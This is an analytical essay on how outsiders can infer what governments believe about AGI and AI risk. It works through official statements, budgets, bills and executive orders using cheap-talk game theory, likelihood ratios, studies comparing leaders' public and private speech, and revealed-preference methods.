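# Inferring what governments believe about advanced AI from budgets, laws and strategies

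## What governments say about advanced AI and what they do

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and officials in the United States, China and Europe have discussed it in public, some with alarm. Their governments also draw up budgets, pass laws, restrict exports and publish strategies. Outsiders have to infer what a government expects from AI using these statements and actions, which do not always seem to reflect the same expectations.

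In September 2024 Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, opened a hearing by telling colleagues that AI as smart as human beings was no longer science fiction. Citing other people's estimates, he said that "one to three years has been the latest prediction" given to the committee (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). An opinion piece in TIME quotes him calling the arrival date of AGI "the 64 billion dollar question". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified that many people inside the leading companies thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some thought one to three. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley wrote a draft framework that calls for licences for companies doing high-risk AI work, an independent oversight body, watermarking rules and liability for harm.

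In March 2025, the New York Times published a column by Ezra Klein headlined "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". It presented an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade. The Biden administration had left office by the time the column ran, so the headline's claim about the government rested on one former official's account. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that Klein was too certain that AGI was imminent. One reader who replied online argued that the government clearly did not know AGI was coming, because officials who believed the AI companies would already be nationalising them or banning their work. The reader also doubted the companies' claims, but thought that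 even a one-in-ten chance of superintelligence by 2028 called for drastic action.

The argument in that reply is that governments cannot really expect advanced AI because they are doing nothing about it. People also reason from action to belief, taking a large investment or a ban on chip sales as a sign that officials expect something enormous. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, comes close to this when it describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of American firms in a race to AGI. It lists investment, executive authority and "regulatory inaction" among the tools Washington uses to do this. The online reader took the absence of regulation as proof that officials had not grasped the situation, while AI Now treats it as a way of running the race. The same fact cannot support both readings equally well, and choosing between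 them requires being clear about exactly what the government is supposed to believe.

### What the words mean

Official documents use "AGI" loosely. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), from the same Senate hearing, quotes the definition in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This differs from "almost all cognitive work" because it counts only work that somebody would pay for, including much physical labour, and requires the system to act on its own. Toner told the senators that the term was not well defined and usually meant AI roughly as capable as a human. In 2024, a group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer acknowledged that nobody agreed on a definition of AGI or the threshold for reaching it, and asked congressional committees to work on a definition (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China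 perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*).

Some officials avoid the term "AGI". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference in May 2025 that the EU had once expected AI to "approach human reasoning" around 2050 and now expected it "already next year", according to the text published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. Her statement is weaker than a prediction of AGI in 2026, because approaching human reasoning is less than reaching it and reasoning is only part of cognitive work. According to The National (2025), an Irish civil liberties group criticized the basis for her claim, writing that she had relied on statements by the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI, all of whom had a commercial motive.

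Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best people in nearly every field. In the US executive branch, it has had a much weaker meaning since September 29, 2026, when the White House issued *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). This executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which points to the existing statutory one: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. Because that definition covers even spam filters, the Department of Energy's announcement of awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science" doesn't show whether anyone at the department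 expects machines to outthink people. Half of the 12 projects in that announcement still had "AI" in their names. Anyone who tracks official belief by counting words will find a jump in the autumn of 2026 that reflects the required change in wording.

An AI catastrophe is mass death, lasting loss of human control, or comparable harm caused by AI or its misuse. Officials rarely say how much harm counts as a catastrophe. In 2024, four senators, including Mitt Romney, wrote that some AI risks "could have catastrophic effects", such as helping someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They associated these risks with "frontier AI". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a document from 2023 may use the term for models that are far behind the frontier in 2026.

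### Four beliefs that come apart

"The government believes in AGI" could mean officials think that AGI is possible, that it is near, that it is dangerous, or that government can do something useful about it. Officials can hold each of these beliefs without holding the next.

According to von der Leyen, the Commission had always assumed that AI would one day come close to human reasoning, but it now expected this about 25 years sooner. A government that still expected it around 2050 could fund some research and leave the rest to its successors without being inconsistent.

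A government can also expect powerful AI soon without fearing it. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to keep the United States ahead in a technology that "many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution". The announcement followed a White House meeting at which, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), company executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. A voluntary accord is a light measure for a technology described in those terms. It is consistent with a president who expects enormous benefits and little danger, but also with one who expects nothing unusual and used the comparison for effect.

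People can also act on a danger they think is unlikely. Representative Don Beyer, in another of the statements that Wasil and Durgin collected, argued that Congress should not ignore the end of humanity "even if there's just a one in a 1000 chance". A legislator who reasons this way will vote for precautions while thinking there is a 99.9% chance they will be unnecessary. Observers who saw only the vote might conclude that the legislator thought the danger much more likely.

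People who infer a government's beliefs from its inaction most often overlook whether officials think government can help, and this omission weakens the inference most. Understanding AI commented on Buchanan that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, but that it is unclear what this would involve. Officials might expect AGI within three years, fear it, and still do nothing visible, because they see no measure that would work or because they think slowing their own companies would give a rival the lead. Governments also neglect undisputed dangers. Health officials know that another pandemic will come, yet many straightforward preparations remain undone.

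Toner's testimony recommended transparency rules for developers, research into measuring AI and making it safe, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical staff in government and clearer liability. She argued that these steps would help if very powerful systems came soon and would help with other AI problems if they did not. That is a good reason to adopt them, but it also makes beliefs harder to infer from policy, because a government's adoption of these steps would be weak evidence of when it expects AGI.

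The Schumer group asked committees to estimate first how likely AGI was, then how large its risks would be, and to base a policy on the results. The request is evidence that the group's four senators thought the matter worth studying, but it reveals little about what they expected the study to find.

### The kinds of official act

Government statements are often cheap talk, meaning that a government gives up nothing by making them, whether or not they are true. Governments usually give up more when they act, but how much varies greatly from one act to another, and news reports tend to blur the differences.

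Governments request, authorise and spend public money in separate steps. In the United States, the president sends Congress a budget request, which shows what the administration wants, or wants to be seen to want. Congress then passes an appropriation, which gives an agency legal authority to spend. The agency pays the money out afterwards, sometimes over several years. A programme can be large in the request but small in actual spending. Budgets also reflect old expectations. In the same speech, von der Leyen said that the EU was working with a budget designed in 2019 and 2020, with 90% of it allocated in advance and less than 4% available for flexible use. Low EU spending on advanced AI in 2025 would therefore partly reflect what officials believed when they designed the budget.

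A bill is a proposal by one or more legislators, and it becomes law only after the legislature passes it and, in the United States, the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. By September 2026 members had introduced dozens of AI bills across both chambers of Congress, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the plan and their idea for a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The proposal is decent evidence about what Sanders and Casar think, but it is evidence about the United States only to the extent that other people vote for it.

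A president can direct the executive branch by executive order without a vote, but a later president can revoke the order. Such an order can also have little reach. The renaming order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants and does not change the statutory definition, as Stanciuc explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider. The day after Trump signed the order, the governor of California told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", and about two months later Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would not adopt the new term as a general name for AI.

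An export rule forbids companies to sell certain goods, such as advanced chips, to certain buyers, or makes them apply for a licence first. An agency issues the rule under statutory powers, and it has the force of law. The rule reduces sales by the country's own firms, so officials have some reason not to issue one lightly, although worry about a rival's ordinary military strength could be enough to prompt it. A strategy, by contrast, sets out aims and priorities but doesn't oblige anyone to do anything unless a budget or a law follows.

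### How far an act should move an estimate

The useful question about any of these acts is how much likelier it would be if the government held the belief than if it did not. The answer is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the act if the belief is present) ÷ (probability of the act if it is absent)

The updated odds equal the odds before seeing the act multiplied by this ratio. The numbers that follow are invented to show the arithmetic.

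Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a certain government expects AGI within five years. The government then launches a crash programme, taking emergency powers, spending vast sums and pulling scientists off other work. The observer judges that a government with this expectation would do so 40% of the time, and one without it 2% of the time. The first figure is 20 times the second, so the observer's odds rise twentyfold to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

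Now suppose the government had instead given a small grant to a university for AI safety research. Governments make small grants for many reasons, so the observer puts the probabilities at 90% and 85%. The ratio is about 1.06, and the estimate rises only from 20% to 21%. The grant may be an excellent idea, but it is weak evidence of what the government believes.

In real cases, people mostly disagree about the ratio's denominator, which is the probability that a government would act the same way without holding the belief. If governments quite often launch crash programmes to create jobs or keep up with a rival, the 2% might really be 20%. The ratio then falls from 20 to 2, and the same programme raises the observer's probability only to 33%. Several acts also can't each count in full if they share a cause. The renaming order, the self-policing accord and the Super Intelligence Force all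 came from one White House within about a week, so multiplying their three ratios together would count the same burst of enthusiasm three times.

The same arithmetic applies when no crash programme appears. On the original figures, this would happen 60% of the time if the government expects AGI and 98% of the time if it does not. The ratio is about 0.6, so the estimate drops from 20% to 13%, a modest fall for evidence the online reader considered decisive. To reach the reader's conclusion, the observer has to assume that a government expecting AGI would almost certainly act, say 95% of the time. Inaction would then lower the estimate to about 1%. The disagreement is therefore over how reliably officials turn expectations into policy, which also depends on what they want and what they are able to do. Economists developed revealed preference, a method of inferring preferences from choices,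 for a related problem.

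## Speeches and statements as evidence of belief

Official statements are often cheap talk, but they can still be evidence of what a government believes. Game theorists have shown that cheap talk can carry information if the speaker and the audience want roughly the same outcome. It carries less as their interests diverge, and the likelihood ratio of a speech moves closer to one.

### What a costless message can convey

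*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something the audience does not. The speaker sends a message, and the audience then chooses an action that affects them both. In every equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour, the speaker divides the scale of possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth falls in.

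An invented example shows why. A minister knows how serious a threat from AI is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the legislature beforehand considers every value equally likely. The legislature wants its response to match the threat. The minister wants a response that is higher by some amount *b*, the minister's bias. If θ is the threat and *a* is the response, each side's loss is the square of the distance between the response it wants and the response it gets:

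legislature's loss = (θ − *a*)²

minister's loss = (θ + *b* − *a*)²

Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the minister reports exact numbers. If the legislature believed them, a minister facing a threat of 0.4 would report 0.5 to get the desired response. The legislature would anticipate this and subtract 0.1, so the minister would add more, until the numbers no longer indicated the size of the threat.

A vaguer report can survive. Let the minister say only "low" or "high", with a dividing line at *t*. After hearing "low", the legislature does best to respond at the middle of the lower range, *t*/2. After "high" it responds at (1 + *t*)/2. The line holds only if a minister facing a threat of exactly *t* is indifferent between the two words, which requires the response that this minister wants, *t* + *b*, to lie halfway between the two responses on offer:

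*t* + *b* = 1/4 + *t*/2, and so *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" threats is 0.3. Saying "low" brings a response of 0.15, and saying "high" brings 0.65. A minister facing a threat of 0.2 wants a response of 0.3, which is nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the minister truthfully says "low". A minister facing a threat of 0.35 wants 0.45, which is nearer to 0.65, and says "high". Neither minister would gain by lying, even though there is no penalty for it.

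The minister can't add a third word, such as "medium". In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, Wolitzky (2024) derives the rule that each range must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. At a bias of 0.1, three ranges would have widths of *w*, *w* + 0.4 and *w* + 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) restates the general rule that a speaker can use at most *N* messages when the bias is at least 1/(2*N*(*N* + 1)) but less than 1/(2*N*(*N* − 1)). Listeners can therefore believe at most two messages when the bias is at least 1/12 but less than 1/4. At 0.25 the dividing line reaches zero, so the minister never says "low" and the legislature learns nothing.

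The table applies these equations to several biases. The last column gives the share of the legislature's expected squared error that the best available set of messages removes.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Dividing lines | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

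The ranges are unequal. At a bias of 0.1, "high" covers the top 70% of the scale and "low" covers the bottom 30%. If a minister is known to want strong action, the legislature therefore learns more from reassurance than from alarm. When an official wants a weaker response than the audience does, reassurance covers most of the scale and an admission of danger is more precise.

These figures are upper limits. Wolitzky notes that there is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the speaker's words are unrelated to the facts and the audience ignores them. Babbling is the only equilibrium if the speaker wants the same response whatever the facts are, as an agency might if it wanted the largest possible budget every year. But such a speaker can still be believable when comparing two things. In an example from the same lecture, a seller has two goods, knows which is better and cares only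 about making a sale. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for both goods, but can believe the seller about which is better because the seller gains equally from selling either. The comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a security agency that always wants more money may reveal little when it calls AI dangerous, but more when it ranks AI above or below other dangers, provided it would get the money either way.

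Witnesses can make public statements vaguer. *Linguistic Indirectness* adds witnesses to the model, and in one version a single witness raises the speaker's effective bias from δ to δ + δ². A speaker with a bias of 0.08 could use three messages in private. With a witness present, the effective bias is 0.0864, just over the 1/12 limit for three messages, so the speaker can use only two. A speaker could therefore be less precise in public without being any less honest.

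People in experiments convey more information than the theory predicts. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) showed a sender one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The sender then sent a message to a partner, who chose an action. The partner earned most by matching the number, while the sender earned most if the action exceeded it by a set amount. As this amount grew, messages became less informative, as the theory predicts. When it was 4, the theory predicts that messages carry no information, so the true number behind a message of "5" should average 5. It averaged 3.25, and was 1 in nearly 44% of cases. The senders were exaggerating, but a partner who knew this could have learned a good deal from the message.

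Cai and Wang attribute the pattern partly to differences between people. Some senders always told the truth and some partners always believed what they heard, while others lied or discounted messages in more calculated ways. Over 31 rounds, people did not clearly learn to behave as the theory predicts. Ministers have more practice and more at stake than these subjects, so the experiment may overstate how much officials reveal. The results are still a reason to treat statements by speakers with a stake in the outcome as some evidence of what they believe.

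Applying the model to real statements requires guessing the bias between the speaker and the audience. Von der Leyen made her prediction about human reasoning in the same speech in which she complained that the EU budget was inflexible. A Commission president who wants more freedom to spend has a reason to describe technology as moving fast. Her prediction would be better evidence of what she expects if she had made it while arguing for the existing budget.

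### Whose belief a speech records

A president's prepared speech usually has several authors, whereas in the model one person knows something and chooses the words. In an interview for the Miller Center's *Presidential Oral Histories*, Aram Bakshian, who managed speechwriting for Ronald Reagan, describes how the staff wrote major addresses and how Reagan took part. His examples include the "Evil Empire" speech and Reagan's 1982 speech to the British Parliament.

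Drafts also pass between offices, whose comments can reveal disagreements not recorded elsewhere. Suppose a science adviser writes that AGI will probably arrive by 2030, the Treasury objects to the date, and the national security staff add a sentence about China. The president might then say that AGI "may arrive sooner than many think, and America must get there first", which everyone involved can accept but which doesn't express any one person's forecast.

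A text that several departments have approved is better evidence of a government's institutional position than a president's remark to reporters. It is worse evidence of what the president personally expects, and those expectations can matter more than the institutional position when the president can redirect policy alone.

Political psychologists face the same problem when they assess leaders they can't interview. *Issues in assessing psychological characteristics at a distance*, the introduction to a symposium on US presidents, lists the difference between prepared and spontaneous material among the methodological problems. One check is to compare a president's prepared speeches with his spontaneous remarks, as Brian Dille did for Reagan and George H. W. Bush. If speechwriters supply a president's apparent outlook, the two should differ.

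However, such a difference could have other causes. The White House picks the subject of a speech, while reporters often pick the subject of a spontaneous answer, so a president may sound more hostile in the answers simply because the questions were about enemies. A close match is also ambiguous, because politicians rehearse answers that their staff have written, and a seemingly spontaneous remark about AI may be one of them.

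### Public words checked against private ones

Researchers can test a leader's public statements directly when the leader's private words survive. John F. Kennedy secretly recorded White House meetings during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Marfleet, 2000) compares newly available private material with the president's public statements. It uses a coding system based on a speaker's verbs to estimate Kennedy's operational code, meaning his basic beliefs about politics, such as whether other states are hostile and whether force works. It then tracks how that code differed between sources and changed during the crisis.

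The results suggested that Kennedy was at first belligerent in private. This is a reason to be cautious about public statements made in an emergency, when the adversary is listening and the speaker is trying to influence what it does next. Jonathan Renshon's 2009 study of Kennedy reached a more encouraging conclusion, that a leader's public statements can reveal private beliefs.

Saddam Hussein is a harder test, because few people would expect a dictator's speeches to be candid. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces found thousands of recordings of his meetings and telephone calls. He wanted a record of what his ministers promised and did not expect outsiders to hear the recordings. Two political scientists compared about 58,000 words of this private speech with 330,000 words of his public speeches and interviews between 1977 and 2000.

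Their software scored the texts on four traits: how hostile Saddam thought others were, how hostile his own approach was, how much control he thought he had over events and how complex his thinking was. It measured complexity by the balance between words such as "possibly" and words such as "absolutely". The researchers scored his speech as a whole and his remarks on the United States, Iran and Israel separately, which gave 16 comparisons between his public and private speech. In 13 of them, his public and private scores fell on the same side of the average for world leaders. The two scores were also within one standard deviation of each other in 13 comparisons.

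On this evidence, he expressed mostly the same beliefs in public and in private, including a hostile view of the world and great confidence in his own influence. But one standard deviation is a generous margin, because under a normal distribution a leader who moved by that much could go from the middle of the group to above 84% of it. The private material also came from meetings with subordinates, where a dictator has reasons to perform, and few of the tapes dated from 2002 and 2003, when outsiders most wanted to know what he was thinking.

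Saddam Hussein spoke more definitely in public than in private. In public, he described the United States as more hostile than he did in private, and he claimed more influence over Israel than he seemed to think he had. If other politicians behave similarly, an official who publicly calls AGI inevitable might say "quite possible" to colleagues. Someone relying on the speech would then be right about which way the official leans but would overestimate how sure the official is.

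These studies also measured general outlook, but most questions about AI are narrower, such as whether a government expects AGI by 2030. A leader can have a consistent worldview while concealing a particular expectation. The Kennedy administration did this over Vietnam. According to Selverstone's *The Kennedy Vietnam Tapes*, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the president privately in October 1963 that "we need a way to get out of Vietnam", while in public the administration embraced the war as part of the struggle against communism. A verb count might have found the same anti-communist outlook in both settings, but it would not have revealed that McNamara wanted a way out.

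### Reasons to talk AI up or down

An official who warns that AI could soon be enormously powerful may get a larger budget, more authority or a central role in the competition with China. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) draws on the idea of securitization, in which people exaggerate a threat to turn an issue into a matter of national security. Lindsay compares AGI to cyberwarfare, where talk of catastrophic attacks has drawn attention away from more common problems such as espionage. Defence contractors and the military offices that buy from them gain from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory in a race to superintelligence. AI companies can also gain from warnings if the resulting safety rules are harder for small competitors to meet.

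Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, which makes it natural to look for an ulterior motive when others predict it. But the argument about incentives does not depend on that forecast, because contractors would profit from alarm however far away AGI was.

The AI Now Institute points to the Strategic Computing Initiative as a precedent. This Reagan-era programme spent about a billion dollars of public money on ambitious AI research. Its backers cited new military capabilities and the fear that Japan would dominate the field, but the programme failed to meet its goals. The institute also argues that AGI can serve as an excuse for inaction. If AGI seems to be coming whatever anyone does, a government can neglect the effects of the AI systems that people already use. An official who wanted to avoid dealing with those effects would therefore talk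 up AGI.

Governments can also have reasons to play AI down. Talk of catastrophe can frighten investors, strengthen the case for regulation and annoy companies that a government regards as allies. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser under Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning the race meant having the world run on American technology. Krishnan's view supports Sacks's goal. Biden officials had kept advanced chips from China partly because they feared that China would reach AGI first. If AGI is not near, there is less reason to withhold the chips and more reason to sell them.

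Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against AI regulation. This background makes the statement more likely whether or not Krishnan believed it, though it does not show that Krishnan was insincere about AGI. An observer who discounts an official's alarm because it helps win funds should also discount a dismissal when it helps defeat a regulation.

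### How companies promoted the race with China

Technology companies help shape these arguments. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer traces how technology companies have used this theme over several years. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on American innovation could let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission to the government on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it for every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright restrictions on training data.

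Companies have cited competition with China to argue both for and against chip controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for tighter controls because China could become dominant if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology. An official can therefore find an expert company to support either policy, with China as the stated reason. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, called this an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

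In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman was speaking privately, but to people who could help provide the money, so the fact that a statement was made in private doesn't make it reliable evidence of what the speaker believes.

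Transformer's main funder also has an interest in the question. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, works on reducing catastrophic risks and would presumably welcome doubts about a race. The article discloses the funding and names Coefficient Giving among the organizations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about AGI and China. Because this criticizes the publication's own funder, it deserves somewhat more weight than criticism of the funder's opponents would.

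Lobbying is better evidence of what companies want than of what officials believe. A senator who repeats a company's warning may have been persuaded by it, already held the view, or found it useful. Transformer grants that some advocates of the AI race narrative sincerely believe it and have legitimate concerns.

### The call for an AGI "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the top recommendation in its annual report. Altman had also used the phrase "Manhattan Project", the name of the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, in 2017.

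It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard without meeting the second. Anyone running a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need to know which one they were trying to reach.

One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's report contained little evidence for this. It had 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States pursue it. A journalist also found basic errors in the report, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a description of OpenAI as a model. The journalist pointed out that China's 2017 national AI plan set targets that looked like ordinary industrial growth,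 including an AI industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030.

A reader who mostly agreed that China had not been racing still thought this criticism was weak. A public plan from 2017 is little evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, since almost everybody had revised their views of AI in between, and getting a product name wrong does not show that AGI is far away. The journalist replied that the commission's failure to find evidence of a race was itself evidence against one. If the commission had found good public evidence, it would almost certainly have cited it in support of its most important recommendation, so the omission suggests that none was available. The omission is weaker evidence against a secret programme, which might leave no public trace or appear only in intelligence that the commission could not print.

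The recommendation is stronger evidence about the commissioners than about China. Their job is to warn Congress about China, so a warning from them is unsurprising. But they could have put something else first, such as shipbuilding or rare minerals, and still looked vigilant. Their ranking is therefore more informative than the warning itself, and it suggests that they took AGI seriously as a strategic prize, or at least thought that Congress would. The interests of individual members complicate this inference. Helberg, who later became a senior State Department official, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a company that sells AI to the military.

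The commission behind the report can recommend a programme but can't create or fund one. Its members would not have had to find the money, so they could ask for a Manhattan Project almost as easily as for a study. For that reason, the report shouldn't be treated as a statement of what the US government expected.

### Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026

President Trump's remarks on AI risk changed within about two months. On September 14, 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed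 careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force goes slightly further than a statement. It has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Counted from the announcement, the deadline is February 1, 2027. Ruberry names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as its leaders, while Fortune names only Clayton. The members include Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the defence secretary and the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

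The seniority of these people suggests that the White House considers AI important. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its tasks include consulting consumers, religious organizations and AI companies. Trump did not specify what powers it would have over those companies. A president who privately expected a catastrophe might create such a group to prepare for stronger action, but a president who expected no catastrophe might also create one to answer public worry without restricting anyone. The group's recommendations and Trump's response to them will be better evidence of what he believes than the group's creation.

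Trump could have made these statements without coming to accept the danger he had dismissed. Someone can think that human extinction is a fantasy and still worry about fraud, cyberattacks or lost jobs, and Trump's reference to "bad elements" did not commit him to any danger as large as the one he had called a hoax. His attitude to regulation also changed less than the word "guardrails" suggests. He attached a condition about China that opponents of almost any rule could invoke, and on November 19 he rejected robust regulation outright.

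His audiences and incentives changed as well. Trump's party faced midterm elections on November 3, which gave him reason to sound both confident about AI and alert to its problems. If he wanted to protect American companies, he also had reason to discourage strict rules abroad when speaking to foreign leaders. All four statements could reflect unchanged beliefs or a modest increase in concern. He may also have gone from not fearing catastrophe to seriously fearing it, but the statements are weak evidence of that, because he could make all of them without naming any measure he would accept.

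### When to give a statement more weight

A statement that serves the speaker's interests may still be sincere and true. People who think that AGI is near are more likely to seek jobs in AI policy, and they may then ask for larger budgets because of what they believe. People also tend to believe what suits them. An official whose office depends on a threat may sincerely overestimate it, and one whose friends run AI companies may sincerely think that their products are safe. Such officials are honest but may be wrong, so an observer who wants to know what governments believe should separate the question of whether a speaker is sincere from the question of whether the speaker is right.

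An incentive to make a statement weakens it as evidence of belief, because people who don't hold the belief become more likely to make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency head would gain money by predicting AGI within five years, and would do so 90% of the time if they believed it and 80% of the time if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.125, so the prediction raises an observer's estimate that the agency head believes it from 20% to about 22%. The prediction is still slight evidence of belief, because having an incentive to say something doesn't prove that the speaker is lying.

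Now suppose that the same words come from an official whose president has dismissed AGI and who risks losing influence by contradicting him. The observer thinks that such an official would speak up 30% of the time if they held the belief and 3% of the time if they didn't. The estimate rises from 20% to about 71%. Most such officials would stay quiet whatever they believed, so the observer would learn little from silence, but speaking out is strong evidence. Statements against the speaker's interest therefore deserve more weight, because they are closer to costly signals when the speaker would clearly suffer for making them.

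A statement that seems to go against the speaker's interest may actually serve it. A minister who warns about AI against the wishes of technology companies may be pleasing voters who distrust them. A company executive who calls the company's own product dangerous may also be advertising its power. To be useful as evidence of belief, a statement should go against the speaker's interest with the audience that matters most to them, and outsiders often have to guess which audience that is.

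Private statements usually deserve more weight than public ones because the speaker has fewer people to impress. Min found that private messages in documents from the Berlin Crisis were more precise than public pronouncements. But privacy may not make a statement more reliable when the listener controls something the speaker wants, as Altman's conversation with intelligence officials shows. For example, a minister's private note to a trusted adviser is better evidence than the same minister's private request to the finance ministry.

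Unscripted answers are less influenced by speechwriters, but their wording can be careless. An official who tells a reporter that AI will be "smarter than all of us" may mean AGI, superintelligence or just an impressive chatbot. The terms in a prepared statement are more likely to be deliberate, though lawyers may have chosen their meaning. An unscripted claim is more trustworthy if the official makes it repeatedly, in similar terms, to audiences who want to hear different things. By that test, there is much stronger evidence that Trump wants to stay ahead of China than that his view of catastrophe has changed.

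## How beliefs can be inferred from an institution's choices

Since the 1930s, economists have tried to infer what people want from what they choose rather than what they say. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer demand without utility, the inner satisfaction that people supposedly maximize, because most economists thought nobody could measure it. He replaced utility with the condition that a shopper's purchases must not contradict each other. Suppose a shopper buys basket A for $10 when basket B costs $8. The shopper could have bought B and saved $2, so the purchase reveals a preference for A. If both baskets cost $9 the next day and the shopper buys B, the purchases violate Samuelson's condition, because no fixed preference can explain both.

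*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces what followed. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stricter version of the condition has the same implications for demand as the old utility theory. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices. Economists now estimate such functions from observed choices and use them to predict other choices.

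Inferring preferences from choices requires knowing, or assuming, what the chooser believes. Beck repeats an example in which Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would make poor predictions about what Sam will eat next. Models of consumers usually assume that shoppers know everything relevant about the goods, which avoids the problem. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, because a theory can refer to states of mind that nobody observes directly and still be testable.

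### Freeway routes and railway stations

Government agencies also leave records of their choices. McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, studied how the California Division of Highways picked routes for new freeways. He used a method he had published the year before, which works back from an organization's decisions to a rule that would have produced them.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the division picks a route that costs $2 million more than another but spares 100 houses. It has acted as if sparing a house were worth at least $20,000. If it refuses to pay an extra $5 million to spare 100 similar houses elsewhere, it has acted as if sparing a house were worth less than $50,000. With many such choices, an analyst can narrow the range and add other considerations. McFadden tested which form of cost-benefit calculation the division used, how it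 implicitly valued indirect costs and benefits, and whether politics influenced the routes. The method works even if nobody at the division wrote the rule down or thought of it.

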